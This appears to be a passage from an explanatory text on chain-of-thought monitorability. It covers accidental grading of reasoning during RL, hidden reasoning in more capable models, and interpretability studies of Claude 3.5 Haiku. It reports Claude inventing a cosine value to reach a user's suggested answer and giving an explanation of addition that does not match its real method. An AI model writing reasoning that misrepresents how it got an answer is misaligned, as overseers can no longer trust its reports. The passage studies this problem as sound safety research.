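Grading the reasoning does not always have a visible effect. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning of several of its models to graders during reinforcement learning. Its researchers found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. They expect that enough pressure would damage monitorability, and OpenAI still aims to avoid grading the reasoning. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agrees with the analysis and mentions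 that Anthropic has made the same mistake. The amount of pressure and what the grader rewards probably both matter, but these two cases are too different to separate the causes.

The reasoning text can become less informative even if no grader reads it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds faulty rewards to a list of causes that includes pressure from monitors, accidental leaks to graders and reasoning in hidden vectors. The list also includes having one model write both the reasoning and the answer, because a reward for the style of the answer can then affect the reasoning too.

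The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in an issue brief that process supervision might improve safety but may require training on the written reasoning. It leaves open whether the benefit would justify a loss of monitorability.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a target that avoids asking whether the reasoning looks good. It rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, in the sense of mutual information:

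I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace).

H is the uncertainty about the model's output, measured before and after reading the trace. If the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, H is one bit before reading. A trace that settles the answer reduces H to zero, so it carries one bit of information, while a trace that fits both answers equally well carries none. The method needs no labels and no monitor that the model could learn to satisfy.

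The researchers first tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of other training, and monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, and monitors predicted unsafe responses better. High mutual information alone doesn't establish that a trace describes the mechanism, because a trace that just announced the answer in advance would also carry the full bit.

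### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Comparing a model's explanation with its mechanism requires knowing the mechanism. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) worked out the mechanism for several short tasks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement for parts of the network, made up of 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a sum that ends in 5. The researchers traced which features drove which others on individual prompts, then suppressed or boosted those features in the original model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

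When the model added 36 and 59, two calculations ran in parallel. One estimated the approximate size of the sum. The other used only the last digits and something like a memorised table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Neither calculation is enough alone, but together they give 95, the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5. Networks that add on a clock face also combine several partial answers, each of which leaves more than one candidate.

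The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. This method is correct, but it isn't the one they had traced.

The two abilities have different origins in training. The model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying digits. It learned to produce sums because correct sums lowered its loss, whatever mechanism produced them. The next-token loss rewarded both abilities without requiring the explanation to match the mechanism. Human explanations in the training data are therefore targets for writing explanations. They can teach a model to carry digits on the page while it still adds another way when it answers directly.

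This finding may not apply to step traces. The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the sum. Steps written before an answer can affect it, as in the small transformers that tracked permutations, although the maze experiments show that they do not always do so. The addition study also does not test whether fine-tuning on carried digits would have changed how the model adds without writing out steps.

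In another of the team's examples, Claude did write its steps before its answer. It had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 but could not calculate the cosine, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find steps that led there. A grader who checked only the multiplication would have approved these steps. Process supervision could catch this case, but only if the grader calculated the cosine, which the model could not do.

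### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Supervision of written steps covers only the reasoning that a model writes, and the unwritten part is growing in current models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning looks like. The first ability improved with better pretraining and some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but based on them, they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A year earlier, OpenAI had found no meaningful harm to monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale used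 then.

The measure of pretraining here is perplexity, which is the ordinary next-token loss in another form:

perplexity = e^L.

A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each position. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence from several sources that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning, and argues that laboratories should publish how the two are related. One would expect this from a coarse target, because text often gives a result without its derivation, and a network that can do the derivation internally predicts the text better. Lowering the usual loss is therefore enough to encourage hidden reasoning, even if nobody aims for it.

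Looped transformers add to the effect because they can do more hidden computation before producing a token. The LOTUS system for word problems is one example, and draganover refers to a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also works this way.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described the chance to read a model's reasoning as valuable but fragile. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected.

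Step rewards are still useful despite these findings, because long tasks require more sequential steps than a model's layers can perform. But that limit changes with each generation, so a problem that once required written steps may later need none. Results on trace faithfulness from one model are therefore a poor guide to its successor.

### Evidence without a known algorithm

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in their survey of this research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Researchers can list the candidate algorithms for permutations or multiplication and test which one a network follows, but nobody has such a list for writing a poem or giving legal advice.

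Studies of large models can still answer narrower questions, such as whether an answer depends on a particular intermediate quantity. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers found features for Texas, turned them down, and activated features for California taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step, even though its only target in this prompt was the next token. The tracing also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both methods.

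Such studies can also show that a model trained with next-token prediction can plan ahead, even though this target scores one word at a time. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, features for possible rhyme words often became active at the end of the first line, before it began the second. Boosting a different word at that point changed how the second line ended. The failure of small models to learn to look ahead in the path-star experiments therefore reflects a difficulty with that task and its training, not a fixed limit of next-token prediction.

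Neither result gives a complete mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased selection of these. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The replacement model leaves out part of the original model's computation. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the original model attended to one word and not another. The researchers also used their own judgment to group and name the features, although they did this before they ran the interventions.

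Failing to find a feature for a step is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped it, but a swap that changes the answer as predicted is good evidence that the step matters for that prompt. The method works best for testing a specific explanation. If a model writes that it found the state first, researchers can replace its internal representation of that state with another and see whether the answer changes to match.
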